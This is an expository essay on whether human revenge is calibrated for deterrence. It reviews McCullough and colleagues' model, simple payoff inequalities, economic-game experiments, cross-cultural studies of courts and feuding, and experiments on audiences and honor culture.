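# Evidence that human revenge is calibrated to deter

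## What it means to say that revenge is calibrated for deterrence

Revenge is harm that a victim imposes on someone in response to a harm received. It can also mean withholding a benefit, such as no longer doing favours for a friend who betrayed you. The avenger usually gives up time or money, or risks a counter-attack. The psychologists McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), attribute 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide to the desire for revenge. Western moralists since the Stoics have often called revenge immoral or irrational. Some biologists and psychologists think instead that it is useful because it makes future harm less likely. If they are right, we should expect people to take more revenge where it can prevent harm and less where it cannot, which is what it means to say that revenge is calibrated to deter.

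### One offence and several reasons to punish it

Suppose Tom presents Priya's analysis to management as his own and gets the credit. Priya is about to leave for a job in another city and another industry. On her last day, the personnel department sends her a confidential form for rating her colleagues, and a bad rating will cut Tom's bonus. She fills it in properly, although this takes the hour she had set aside for saying goodbye.

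Her reason is retribution if she thinks Tom deserves to lose the money whatever he does afterwards. It is special deterrence if she wants him to stop taking credit for other people's work, and general deterrence if she wants the rest of the office to hear what happened to him and learn from it. McCullough and colleagues borrow the last two terms from criminal law.

Both deterrent reasons are weak in this case. If Tom never finds out why his bonus shrank, the cut can't deter him, and it can't deter colleagues who never hear of it. Since Priya is leaving, any improvement in Tom's conduct will benefit the people who stay rather than Priya. Evolutionary claims about revenge mostly concern deterrence that protects the punisher and the punisher's kin and allies, rather than everybody else.

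Priya's rating is second-party punishment, because she is the person Tom harmed. If her deskmate Lena, who lost nothing, gave Tom the same rating, that would be third-party punishment. Lena would then be punishing Tom herself, whereas members of an audience only find out what happened.

Retribution is a reason for punishing and revenge is a kind of act, so either can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) reports Robert Nozick's view that revenge is personal and involves pleasure in another's suffering, whereas retribution need involve no emotion, or only pleasure at justice being done. The same entry describes a case that separates desert from deterrence. A judge must sentence a rapist whom illness has since left unable to offend again. The judge could let him live at leisure on a tropical island, provided that he regularly poses in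 prison clothes for films that will go online as proof of hard time. The films can deter potential offenders as long as nobody discovers the trick. Many people still feel that he ought to get something worse, and the deterrent effect of this particular sentence can't explain that feeling.

### Motive and function

The word "deterrence" has two uses in this literature, and a fair amount of argument comes from mixing them up. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, treat retribution and deterrence as proximate motives, meaning the feelings or goals that move a person at the time. McCullough and colleagues, when they write that revenge is for deterrence, mean an ultimate function: the effect for which natural selection favoured the disposition. (Learning can give a habit a function too. A child may go on hitting back because hitting back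 stopped the teasing.)

*Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) uses fever as an example. One can explain a fever by the mechanisms that detect the relevant cues and raise body temperature, and by how those mechanisms develop in the individual. One can also explain it by its evolutionary history and by the advantage that the capacity for fever gave to those who had it, even though nobody runs a temperature with the intention of fighting an infection. These explanations answer different questions, so they can all be true.

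Priya can be sincere when she says that Tom deserves it even if her readiness to feel this way evolved because it deterred people like Tom. McCullough and colleagues think we also need to explain why hurting someone who hurt you feels good. One possible explanation is that people who felt this pleasure were exploited less often. Anger would then deter exploitation without the angry person calculating anything, much as hunger makes people eat even if they know nothing about nutrition.

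It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer a calculating motive from a self-serving function. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* finds this mistake in the work of some theorists of cooperation. They accept that ultimate explanations leave motives open, yet they write as if people who help in expectation of return must be shrewd egoists. Robert Trivers, who developed the theory of reciprocal altruism, had himself proposed moralistic aggression as a mechanism behind it.

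If either account would lead us to expect people to feel that wrongdoers deserve punishment, then finding that feeling does little to show which account is right, though how far retributive feelings count against deterrence is disputed. Deciding between the accounts requires better evidence from elsewhere.

### The test

The evidence that revenge is calibrated for deterrence comes from when people punish and when they hold back. If revenge has the function of deterring, it should respond to the conditions under which it can deter. McCullough and colleagues accept that the hypothesis is in trouble if the psychology of revenge lacks features suited to deterrence. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) adds a restriction that much of the older literature ignored. A result that two theories both predict does not favour either over the other, so only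 predictions unique to one theory can count in its favour.

The restriction rules out some apparent evidence, such as the fact that people take intentions into account when they punish. In *Punishment*, Raihani and Bshary (2019) argue that special deterrence predicts that people will punish intentional harm more than accidents, since someone who meant to cause harm is likely to do it again. But people who punish according to desert would also do this, because deliberate wrongs are the standard case of deserving punishment.

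The test also does not require revenge to always work. Krasnow and colleagues point out that predators sometimes catch fleeing prey, yet nobody concludes that fleeing has some function other than escape. McCullough and colleagues likewise count an outburst at a rude driver as revenge, even if the two will never meet again. Allowing for such misfires is reasonable but risky, because if every misfire can be explained away, no evidence can count against the theory. Safer evidence comes from testing whether the amount of punishment changes when one condition that matters for deterrence changes, while the offence and what the punisher gives up stay the same.

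### Three predictions

A little bookkeeping shows which conditions those are. Let punishing cost the victim *c*, and let each repetition of the offence cost the victim *h*. After every encounter the same two people meet again with probability δ, the continuation probability, so the expected number of further meetings is δ/(1 − δ). That is 9 when δ is 0.9, 1 when δ is 0.5, and 0 on Priya's last day. Let *q* be the amount by which punishment lowers the offender's chance of offending at each later meeting. Finally, let *n* be the expected number of later meetings with other people who know of the punishment, and *r* the amount by which that knowledge lowers their chance of offending. Ignoring counter-attacks and damage to the relationship, punishing pays for the victim when

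*c* < *h* × [ *q* × δ/(1 − δ) + *r* × *n* ]

For Priya's confidential form everything inside the brackets comes to zero.

If revenge is calibrated to deter, people should punish more when others will know of it, because raising *n* increases the benefit of punishing. Pure retribution implies no such audience effect, since Tom deserves the same penalty whether or not anyone else knows of it. News that somebody punished Tom would be enough to protect the office in general, but for revenge to protect the avenger in particular, the audience must also know who punished him. Punishing in public can also make the punisher look good, and Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, mention signalling one's trustworthiness as a separate reputational function. An audience effect would therefore be evidence against pure retribution, but it would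 not establish deterrence.

**Future encounters.** Raising δ also raises the return. Krasnow and colleagues argue that a person who punishes in private can gain from it only if the relationship continues, so people should punish the partners they mean to keep and walk away from the rest. Under pure retribution, the prospect of another meeting is irrelevant. The prediction is again less clear than it looks, because a long future together also gives the victim more to lose. *Why Motive Matters* (2025) calls the estimated lifetime worth of keeping the relationship the offender's association value. An experiment might find no effect of future encounters because these two effects cancel.

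**Offender acknowledgment.** If Tom sees only a smaller bonus, *q* is zero. To learn anything, he must connect the loss with what he did to Priya and, as McCullough and colleagues explain, infer that she would respond the same way to a similar offence. Deterrence therefore predicts that people will prefer open punishment to hidden punishment, which lowers the offender's payoff without the offender learning of the punishment. It also predicts that avengers will care about signs that the offender understands why he was punished. On the simplest version of retribution, the loss itself is enough. Crockett and colleagues base their experiment on this contrast, reasoning that people who spend money on hidden punishment cannot be spending it to deter.

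Some retributivists, however, hold a more complex view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls communicative retributivism. They think wrongdoers deserve censure, and that the hardship serves partly to give the censure its meaning. They therefore also have reason to want Tom to understand, so acknowledgment is probably the weakest of the three inputs for telling the accounts apart.

The lesson Tom learns, *q*, is part of a product in the inequality, so it is worth nothing to Priya if she never sees him again. People who badly want a stranger to understand the lesson are therefore not acting in line with the inequality, at least not for the situation they are in. They might be following a rule of thumb that was useful when most encounters were repeated and observed, which is the mismatch hypothesis.

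If all three predictions failed, revenge might still serve a competitive function rather than a retributive one. Raihani and Bshary argue that punishment often serves this function by leaving the target worse off relative to the punisher, whether or not anyone's behaviour changes. The punisher gains this advantage even without an audience, future interactions or an offender who understands the punishment.

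### The games

Many of the relevant experiments use a few games in which people, often strangers, make decisions about real money. Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) set out the standard rules in *Economic Games*.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give a second player, who can do nothing in reply. This makes the game a useful baseline, because it leaves no room for revenge. In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, and then neither player gets anything. Rejecting $2 out of $10 therefore costs the second player $2 and the first player $8. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

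In the trust game, a trustor has 3 units and can keep them or give them to a trustee. If the trustor gives them away, the experimenter triples them, which brings the trustee's total to 12. The trustee can then split this equally, leaving each player with 6, or keep everything, leaving the trustor with nothing. The standard game has no punishment, but Crockett and colleagues add a final stage in which a player receives 5 Swiss francs and can spend any of it to reduce the trustee's payoff, by 0.20 francs for every 0.10 spent.

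In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **First player defects** | 7, 1 | 3, 3 |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does (7 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, 3 rather than 1 if the other defects), but two defectors earn only 3 each when they could have earned 5 each by cooperating. If the pair plays repeatedly, a player can answer defection with defection. McCullough and colleagues admit that this response is ambiguous, since it hurts the partner but also saves the player from earning 1 again.

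The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Suppose four players have 10 units each and can put any amount into a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If everyone contributes everything, each finishes with 20. If one player contributes nothing, the three contributors get 15 and the free-rider gets 25. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others gave and can pay to reduce another player's earnings, typically by three units for each unit spent. A contributor who spends 2 units finishes with 13 and leaves the free-rider with 19. This shrinks the gap between them from 10 to 6, even if nobody contributes more in the next round.

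That last feature makes a single game hard to interpret, because deterrence, payback and dislike of being worse off than someone else can all lead to the same choice. Claessens and colleagues tried to separate these motives by giving 2,010 people in Britain and the United States six one-off games. In each game, another player might take £0.20, usually from the participant, who could pay £0.10 to punish them. In one game, a computer decided whether the theft took place. In another, paying £0.10 took only £0.10 from the other player, so punishing could not change the gap between them. Each motive implies a different pattern across the twelve decisions. Fifteen people matched the deterrent pattern exactly, 136 matched the egalitarian one (punishing only where this makes payoffs more equal), and 873 never punished.

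These figures count against the view that most people habitually deter thieves, but they tell us much less about calibration. The games were anonymous and the players would not meet again, so someone whose revenge was well calibrated for deterrence would have kept the ten pence. We therefore cannot use these games to distinguish such a person from someone who never punishes anybody.

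## How retaliation can change what an offender expects to gain

Tom took the credit for Priya's analysis because he expected to gain by it. By punishing him, Priya may be able to change what he expects to gain from another theft, though she can't undo the first one. McCullough and colleagues describe the steps by which this could happen, starting with what Priya learned about Tom from the theft.

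### What a harm reveals

The central idea is the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight that one person gives to another's welfare relative to his own. If Tom's ratio toward Priya is 1, he counts her losses as heavily as his own gains. If it is one half, he will cost her up to £2 to gain £1. At zero he ignores her losses, and below zero he will accept some loss himself to harm her. Petersen, Sell and colleagues propose in *Evolutionary Psychology and Criminal Justice* that the mind stores such a ratio for each person we deal with and keeps adjusting it.

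Priya can't observe Tom's ratio, but she can infer an upper limit. If the credit raised his bonus by £200 and lost her a promotion worth £1,000, and he knew it would, then he values a pound of hers at 20 pence at most. If his bonus had gone up by £900, the limit would be 90 pence, and he might still care about her nearly as much as about himself. Victims should therefore consider the offender's gain as well as their own loss. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which people judged theft more leniently when the thief was trying to feed a needy family. This is weak support, because someone who punishes according to desert would probably be lenient in that case too.

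McCullough and colleagues suppose that we get angry when an act reveals a lower ratio than we expected from that person. A low ratio alone is not enough. Strangers almost never offer us the money in their wallets, and nobody resents it. Parents put up with babies who wake them every night. The angry victim then tries to raise the ratio by harming the offender or withdrawing help. Petersen and colleagues expect that between people who already cooperate, the main threat is the loss of that cooperation.

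None of this is meant to make Tom like Priya. Petersen and colleagues think he has two ratios toward her: a monitored ratio, which governs how he treats her when she might find out and respond, and an intrinsic ratio for when she can't. An employee who is careful around a feared colleague and runs him down in private has a high monitored ratio and a low intrinsic one. Revenge raises only the monitored ratio, so it should protect the avenger only against harms that she would detect. Public goods games fit this: free-riding climbs quickly once experimenters take away the option to punish. (Raising the intrinsic ratio is the job of forgiveness, the other half of McCullough and colleagues' model.)

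### What the offender has to work out

Suppose an offender gains 2 units by doing 1 unit of harm, and the victim then makes him lose 3. He has come out behind, but that loss is now as much in the past as his gain. It will deter him only if he expects the same thing to happen next time. For that he has to

1. compare the loss with what he gained from the offence;
2. see that the victim imposed the loss because of the offence;
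3. conclude that the victim would do it again;
4. work out which other acts would provoke the same response;
5. store the result as greater caution toward that victim.

Priya's confidential form fails at the second step. Because of that step, Petersen and colleagues expect punishers to tell offenders what the punishment is for, as courts do with an indictment. The fourth step is harder than it looks, because Tom may learn not to present Priya's analyses as his own and still see nothing wrong with using her slides.

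The conclusion at the third step may be false. Someone who took revenge once may let the next offence pass because she is tired, or because the drawbacks of revenge are too great this time. Potential avengers therefore benefit from looking consistent. McCullough and colleagues mention Thomas Schelling's point that a state that wants to prevent wars must show that it is willing to retaliate even when a war is nearly over.

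Observers have to draw these conclusions from less direct evidence. A colleague who hears that Priya punished Tom must know why she did it, decide whether his own plan counts as the same sort of offence, and guess how she would respond.

### When retaliation pays

The earlier inequality used a single number, *q*, for the effect of punishment on the offender. It helps to split that number in two, because an offender may fail to understand a punishment that would otherwise have deterred him. The version below is an illustration and not a published formula. Retaliation pays when

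*u* × *d* × *L* × *w*/(1 − *w*) + *n* × *g* > *c*

As before, *c* is the avenger's cost. The harm of each repeat offence is now *L* (previously *h*), and the continuation probability is now *w* (previously δ). The offender understands the punishment with probability *u*, and if he does, his probability of offending at each later meeting falls by *d*. There are *n* observers, and *g* is how much less harm each is expected to do to the avenger because of the lesson.

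Let *L* be 10, *d* 0.3, *g* 1 and *c* 3.

| Situation | *w* | *u* | *n* | Return | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another meeting unlikely, no observers | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | No |
| Another meeting likely, no observers | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
| Another meeting unlikely, five observers | 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 5.75 | Yes |
| Offender doesn't understand, no observers | any | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

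If there are no observers and the offender understands, retaliation breaks even when the probability *w* is 0.5. The return rises much faster than *w*, so a fourfold increase in *w*, from 0.2 to 0.8, multiplies the return by sixteen.

The benefit from observers doesn't depend on what the offender understands or on meeting him again. Five observers bring a benefit of 5 even if the offender understands nothing, so revenge that kills the offender can still be worthwhile if enough people hear about it. Those five observers make retaliation worthwhile when *w* is 0.2, but it is already worthwhile without them when *w* is 0.8. An experimenter who adds an audience to a long relationship might therefore see no change in whether people punish, even if those people were following the inequality exactly.

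The inequality is simplified, and assumes that a lesson lasts for the whole relationship and that the offender doesn't retaliate in turn. Nobody thinks avengers calculate it. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns* (2026) describes punitive feelings as imperfectly suited to deterrence.

### Evidence that the threat changes behaviour

Retaliation can't deter unless people behave better when they expect it. A simple test is to compare the ultimatum game, in which the second player can reject an offer, with the dictator game, in which she can't. McCullough and colleagues put typical offers at roughly 40 percent of the money in the first game and 28 percent in the second. Out of $10, the first player offers about $2.80 when the second player can't retaliate and $4 when she can, so the threat accounts for about 30 percent of the ultimatum offer. In a 2003 experiment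 by Andreoni and co-workers, retaliation was cheaper, because the second player could pay one unit to take five from the first. First players again transferred more than in the dictator game, and more still when the second player could also reward them.

These results show that people expect strangers to retaliate, but not why strangers do so. In a game played only once, rejecting an offer can't bring a better one later. Players profit from the threat of rejection only when their partners expect them to reject a low offer and so don't make one, which means that researchers may see very little revenge where deterrence works well.

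McCullough and colleagues also describe an experiment that Diamond published in 1977. Undergraduate men wrote an essay, and an accomplice of the experimenter criticised it harshly. A day later, the men could give the critic ten electric shocks (the shocks were fake) and choose the strength of each. The half who believed they would then swap places and receive shocks themselves gave weaker ones. Fear of retaliation evidently restrains people even when they have a grievance. But in this case the threat reduced revenge, and people who hope to deter by retaliating face the same fear.

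Molm's data, from five laboratory studies, cover much longer exchanges. Pairs of people negotiated over 250 consecutive trials in which they could reward each other, punish each other or withhold a reward. Pairs who punished in response to a punishment or a withheld reward also rewarded each other more often, and the partner who retaliated more gained more from the exchange. Pairs who punished regardless of what the other had just done rewarded each other less. The second step in the list above would lead us to expect this, because a partner who is punished whatever he does learns nothing from the punishment. These findings are only associations, because the players chose for themselves how to punish. People who pay close attention to their partners may be better at both rewarding and retaliating.

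McCullough and colleagues tentatively conclude from research on public goods games that punishment raises contributions most when it costs little relative to the damage it does, when players interact many times, and when they can tell each other what they intend. These conditions correspond fairly well to a low *c*, a high *w* and a high *u*. However, the finding concerns when punishment works, and people might still fail to punish more when it would work better.

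Threats of sanctions can also make people cooperate less. Houser, Xiao and colleagues (2005) start from this observation in *When Punishment Fails* and use one-off investment games to separate the effect of the threatener's intentions from that of the incentives. In a gift-exchange experiment by Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson, punishment increased cooperation only when it was powerful and the punisher had publicly committed to it in advance. A public commitment leaves the offender little to infer, but revenge usually comes without one, so spontaneous retaliation may deter less than the ultimatum game suggests.

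There is less evidence about how retaliation affects observers. Dickinson, Dutcher and Rodet, in *Observed Punishment Spillover Effects*, found that people who watch punishment outside their own group behave differently inside it. But revenge protects the avenger from observers only if they become more careful with the avenger in particular, and a spillover between groups can't show that.

### Counter-revenge

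Offenders can take revenge too. Suppose there is an even chance that the offender strikes back and does 10 units of harm. The avenger's expected loss from retaliating rises from 3 to 8. Retaliation is still worthwhile when *w* is 0.8, because the return is 12, but it is no longer worthwhile for the avenger with five observers, whose return is 5.75.

A single mistake can set off a long series of retaliations. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player following tit for tat cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. If both players follow this strategy and one defects by accident, the other defects in the next round, and with the payoffs given earlier they take turns earning 7 and 1. Each averages 4 a round, instead of the 5 they would have earned by continuing to cooperate. If a second mistake makes both defect in the same round, each earns 3 a round from then on. More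 forgiving strategies can break the cycle, and McCullough and colleagues report that these strategies get more cooperation from people than tit for tat does when mistakes are possible.

In experiments with real players, punishing often costs the players at least as much as they gain from the extra cooperation. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) studied groups in which earlier punishment affected how well members could cooperate later. When high contributors punished too readily, the group tended to get into wasteful rounds of punishment and retaliation. When they were more patient, even groups that had started badly did well.

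People seem to consider the risk of counter-attack. According to McCullough and colleagues, men respond to provocation more aggressively than women do, and this difference is largest in experiments where women run the greater risk of being attacked in return. Stronger men also get angry more easily and have been in more fights. Both findings make sense if revenge depends on how dangerous it is, but they would also make sense if people fought simply to get their way and not to deter anyone.

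### Where courts take over from avengers

Many societies have had to contain counter-revenge without a police force. *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies* (Fitouchi and Singh, 2023) describes a ceremony that Yolngu clans in Australia sometimes held after a killing. The victim's clan threw spears with the stone heads removed at the killer's clan, then spears with the heads on at the killer. The ceremony ended when a member of the victim's clan stabbed the killer through the thighs. This gave the victim's side some revenge but limited it. Fitouchi and Singh also examined 97 offences among the Kiowa of North America and 302 among the Mentawai of Indonesia, and reviewed the procedures of the Nuer in South Sudan. Third parties mostly tried to settle the quarrel, and offenders mostly paid to win forgiveness.

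If institutions can take the place of revenge, private revenge should be less common where institutions are stronger. In 1992, Ericksen and Horton compared how 186 societies responded when an outsider killed, injured or insulted someone's relative. In 90 percent of them, they found clear evidence that people retaliated or that the law had banned retaliation. Some of these societies may therefore no longer have practised revenge, but McCullough and colleagues reason that a ban implies it had once been a problem. Individuals mostly avenged themselves in foraging societies, while kin groups took revenge in tribal societies, especially those that prized manly honour. Formal adjudication replaced private revenge where outside powers imposed the rule of law, or where people had good resources to pass on to their children and so had more to lose from disorder.

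In *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method, coding 3,961 passages of ethnography from 60 societies. Passages were less likely to describe victims punishing offenders themselves if the society had more specialised labour and more political integration. The odds were about 27 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in a combined measure of the two. The researchers had also predicted effects of community size, intensive resource use and strong kinship, but none of these had a clear effect in a model that included all the predictors. About 3 percent of passages described punishment by victims, while 37 percent described punishment by others. However, the researchers searched for passages under subject headings such as police and sanctions, which probably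 favoured official punishment over private revenge.

Under the deterrence account, revenge declines where there are courts because victims gain less by retaliating when courts already deter offenders. But a state that punishes avengers would also discourage victims who cared only about desert, and such victims might also choose not to retaliate because the court had given the offender what he deserved. Even a perfect correlation between courts and the decline of revenge would therefore be weak evidence about what revenge is for.

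Societies with courts also differ from societies without them in many other ways. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* reports that forms of punishment vary with food storage, dependence on hunting and social stratification. Fleising and Goldenberg (1987), in *Ecology, Social Structure, and Blood Feud*, tested the suggestion that ecology explains the known correlation between close-knit social networks and feuding. Comparisons within a single city have the same problem. In St. Louis, retaliatory killings were most common in the most deprived neighbourhoods, where one might expect little faith in the police, but McCullough and colleagues concede that violence of every kind may have been more common there.

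An honour culture may also keep institutions weak, according to a model described in Broadstreet's *Revenge*. In the model, people in such a culture punish cheats and exploit anyone who fails to punish. A state that enforces the law penalises avengers along with cheats, which undermines the protection people already have. These societies therefore have reason to adopt courts in fewer circumstances than societies whose members simply avoid known cheats. The same essay mentions Roger Gould's study of court records in Corsica, which found that revenge was rare on an island known for its honour culture. A count of revenge killings can't show whether the threat worked so well that Corsicans seldom had to carry it out, or whether they were less vengeful than their reputation.

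The settlement of the Canadian Prairies between 1890 and 1920 offers a somewhat better comparison, because the Mounties, Canada's mounted police, reached some places later than others. *The Mounties, Hockey Violence, and the Origins of Peace in the Canadian Prairies* (Past Speaks, 2015) introduces a paper in which the economist Pascual Restrepo uses this history to study how the state's control of force shapes cultures of violence. According to *Canada's History of Violence*, communities that were at least 62 miles from a Mountie fort when they were settled had 45 percent more homicides per head in 2014 than communities closer to one, after allowing for population size and urbanisation. The police have long covered the whole region, so the gap should have closed if people adjusted quickly to the protection available. It may persist because people in those places still treat restraint as weakness,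 in which case a reputation for retaliating would still be useful whether or not the police come when called. But these figures cover all homicides and don't separate revenge killings from those committed during robberies.

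## Whether victims retaliate more when others are watching

Homicide figures like those from the Prairies seldom record who was watching, but researchers running an experiment can control who sees an offence and what the victim hears from the witnesses afterwards. McCullough and colleagues read the laboratory research as showing that victims retaliate more in front of an audience, although they mention an exception. There are only a few such experiments, most of them decades old, and some measured general toughness rather than retaliation.

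Suppose Tom takes credit for Priya's analysis in a meeting, in front of six colleagues who know it was hers, and she responds more harshly than she would have in private. Her anger may serve to warn the six against trying the same thing, which would be general deterrence. She may want them not to think her a pushover, which psychologists call saving face. The presence of other people may have agitated her, so that she would have done anything more forcefully. Or one of the six may have urged her not to let him get away with it.

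Victims may retaliate to save face, and that motive could itself have evolved to deter, since people who hated to look weak may have been exploited less. If deterrence is its function, victims should care most about looking weak in front of people who could exploit them later. Someone who only wants to save face might care just as much about looking weak in front of people who never could.

### Being told that one looks weak

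In 1968 the psychologist B. R. Brown had an accomplice systematically exploit participants in a bargaining experiment. According to Johnson's *Compliance, deterrent threats, and the need to save face*, an audience then told some participants that they looked foolish and weak, and told others, who had been exploited in much the same way, that they looked good. The humiliated participants were more likely to retaliate and did so more severely, even though retaliating reduced their own earnings. Pure retribution can't easily explain this difference, since both groups had suffered much the same offence.

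Both groups had an audience, however, so this comparison shows the effect of what an audience thinks, not of having one. The excitement of being watched is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although hearing that you look weak is surely more upsetting than hearing that you look good. Brown's audience may also have provoked the retaliation, since telling a man who has just lost money to a cheat that he looks weak is close to a dare.

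*Willingness to defend a counterattitudinal position* reports that in Brown's later experiments, people gave up money to avoid looking foolish while performing for an audience that was judging them. They had no offender to deter, so people seem to pay to save face even when they aren't retaliating. This makes it harder to attribute the results of the bargaining experiment to deterrence.

Johnson ran a small experiment in 1971. Twenty male students each led an imaginary nation in a race across a map against a rival, who was the experimenter's accomplice. The best goal was worth 3,000 points and the next best 1,000. Once the student had set off for the best goal, the rival sent a note threatening to fine him 3,000 points if he went there. A third person watched and plotted the moves on a large wall map. When this observer was a man, nine of the ten students gave way at once and the tenth gave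 way later. When the observer was an attractive woman, two gave way at once, four gave way later and four never did. The fine would have cancelled out the points for the best goal, so standing firm was a poor way to earn points.

Defying a threat isn't the same as retaliating, but both can mean giving up money to avoid being pushed around. Johnson used a female observer because earlier research suggested that young men worry more about how they look in front of women. Saving face explains more easily than deterrence why a man would show more firmness to a woman recording the moves than to another man, who seems at least as likely to threaten him in future. With ten students in each condition, though, the result may depend a good deal on who the observers were.

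### Power and the sympathetic observer

An audience can also affect how much retaliation is likely to harm the victim who retaliates. Kim, Smith and Brigham, in *Effects of power imbalance and the presence of third parties on reactions* (1998), had an accomplice treat participants unjustly at the start of their interaction. The accomplice had either more or less power than the participant. With no third party present, powerful victims took more revenge on weak offenders than weak victims took on powerful ones. When a third party who cared about justice was present, weak victims took more revenge than powerful ones.

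McCullough and colleagues cite this work as evidence that victims retaliate more when they know that the audience understands how unjustly they were treated. But if retaliating in public helps victims by warning observers, both groups should have become more vengeful, and there is no obvious reason why their order should reverse. A weak victim may instead have counted on the third party for protection against a counter-attack, which would lower *c*, the cost of retaliating, in the earlier inequality. A powerful victim may have held back to avoid looking like a bully. Either change could have produced the reversal, even if retaliation deterred no one in the audience.

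### Arguments in the street

McCullough and colleagues, citing Felson's *Impression management and the escalation of aggression and violence* (1982), report that a third person's presence doubles the likelihood that an argument between two men in the street will turn violent. Unlike Brown, Felson could not decide which quarrels would have an audience, so being watched may not explain the difference. Quarrels with a third person present may more often take place outside bars at closing time, or the third person may be a friend of one of the men and might join in.

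*Third parties, violence, and conflict resolution* analysed security-camera footage of 42 incidents involving 312 people, comparing those that ended in violence with those that did not. Third parties were more likely to calm things down than to escalate them, and this tendency grew with the size of the group. This makes it hard to believe that bystanders double the risk of violence mainly by encouraging it. But the footage can't show what the same antagonists would have done alone, so Felson could still be right that men fight more readily when somebody is watching.

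Aggressive bystanders may be reacting to a quarrel that is already getting worse. *Third Parties Mirror the Aggression of the Antagonists* (2022) used video to examine this possibility and, as the title indicates, found that third parties' aggression follows that of the people quarrelling. Counting aggressive bystanders at violent incidents would therefore exaggerate how much violence they cause. Another study that builds on Felson's work, *How to start a fight*, follows the words, gestures and movements in a recorded encounter from beginning to end. Such recordings can at least show whether the first shove came before or after a bystander spoke.

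### Public and private insults

Experiments on honour should have produced the clearest audience effect. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) traces the norm to the history of the American South, where many settlers came from herding regions on the fringes of Britain. Herds are easy to steal and the law was often far away, so a man who let an insult pass marked himself as someone others could rob. Retribution had to follow "as a warning to the community". This account uses general deterrence to explain where the norm came from.

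The researchers recruited white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. As each student walked down a corridor, an accomplice bumped into him, called him an "asshole" and left through a door. Control participants walked down the corridor without being bumped. In the first experiment, with 83 students, the insulted men later completed a story in which a man makes repeated passes at another man's fiancée. The second, with 173 students, measured cortisol, a stress hormone, and testosterone, which is associated with dominance and aggression. In the third, with 148 students, a man shook each participant's hand and then rated how domineering the participant was.

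| | Southerners, no insult | Southerners, insulted | Northerners, no insult | Northerners, insulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended the story with violence or a threat of it | 20% | 75% | 55% | 41% |
| Rise in cortisol | 42% | 79% | 39% | 33% |
| Rise in testosterone | 4% | 12% | 4% | 6% |
| Domineering manner (rating) | 2.95 | 3.90 | 3.35 | 3.61 |

The third experiment also included a game of chicken, in which a man six feet three inches tall and weighing 250 pounds walked straight at the participant down a corridor too narrow for two. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about 108 inches away, while insulted southerners waited until he was 37 inches away. The insult made little difference to northerners.

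In the second and third experiments, some students were insulted in front of witnesses and others in an empty corridor. Cohen and colleagues expected stronger effects in public, but witnesses made no reliable difference to the hormones, the game of chicken or the handshake, so the researchers combined the two groups. Southerners' cortisol rose somewhat more after a private insult, though this could easily be chance. There was no sign that witnesses made the insult more stressful, though we would expect them to if audiences increase retaliation by raising arousal.

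Witnesses did affect what southerners believed. Those whom the accomplice had insulted in public thought that a witness now saw them as less manly, tough and courageous, though not as less attractive or likeable in general. They rated their own manliness no lower. Southerners insulted in private expected no such damage to their reputation. The publicly insulted men shook hands with the witness, so they had a chance to correct his impression. Yet they were not reliably more domineering toward him than privately insulted southerners were toward a man who had seen nothing, although both the face-saving and deterrence accounts predict that they would be.

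This failure is weak evidence for two reasons. The third experiment had only 60 southerners, roughly 20 in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate effect. More importantly, nobody had an opportunity to retaliate. The man who gave the insult had gone, and the researchers measured how participants behaved toward people who had done nothing to them. A southerner who stares down a stranger may be repairing his reputation or may just be in a bad mood, but he isn't retaliating against the stranger.

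Southerners did present themselves as tougher in public when given a supposed test of toughness. In front of two other men, each participant chose how strong a series of electric shocks he would accept, and he could lower the level once the others had left. Nobody received any shocks. On average, southerners chose 13 volts more in public than in private, and northerners 4 volts more, but the insult did not change these differences. The southerners' choices look like a standing habit of appearing tough, which might deter people, but they aren't evidence that victims retaliate more when someone is watching.

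The experiments support the view that upbringing affects how men respond to an insult, but not the prediction that witnesses make the response stronger. No result could count against deterrence if we explained the strong reaction to private insults by evolutionary mismatch, the idea that people still react as if they lived in a small community, where most insults would soon have become known.

### Rejections that nobody sees

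The exception that McCullough and colleagues mention is an ultimatum game experiment that Bolton and Zwick published in 1995. *Dictator game giving* (Bolton, Katok and Zwick, 1998) describes its design. The first player could split $4 equally or propose an unequal division, which ranged from $2.20 and $1.80 to $3.80 and $0.20. The second player could accept or reject. Each person played ten games, each with a different partner. The experimenters could see what each player did in one version but not in another.

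If both players care only about money, the first player proposes the unequal division and the second accepts it. This happened in 30 percent of the last fifty games when the experimenters could observe the players, and in 46 percent when they could not. People usually cite the experiment as showing that hiding rejections barely changes them, but the remaining games include both rejections and equal offers, so we can't tell from these percentages how often people rejected. The difference of eight games is at least in the direction we would expect if people retaliated more when watched. In a third version, a second player who rejected the unequal division lost his own share but left the first player's untouched. In all of the last fifty games of this version, the first player proposed the unequal division and the second accepted it. Bolton and colleagues reasonably conclude that the power to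 punish mattered much more than the experimenters' presence.

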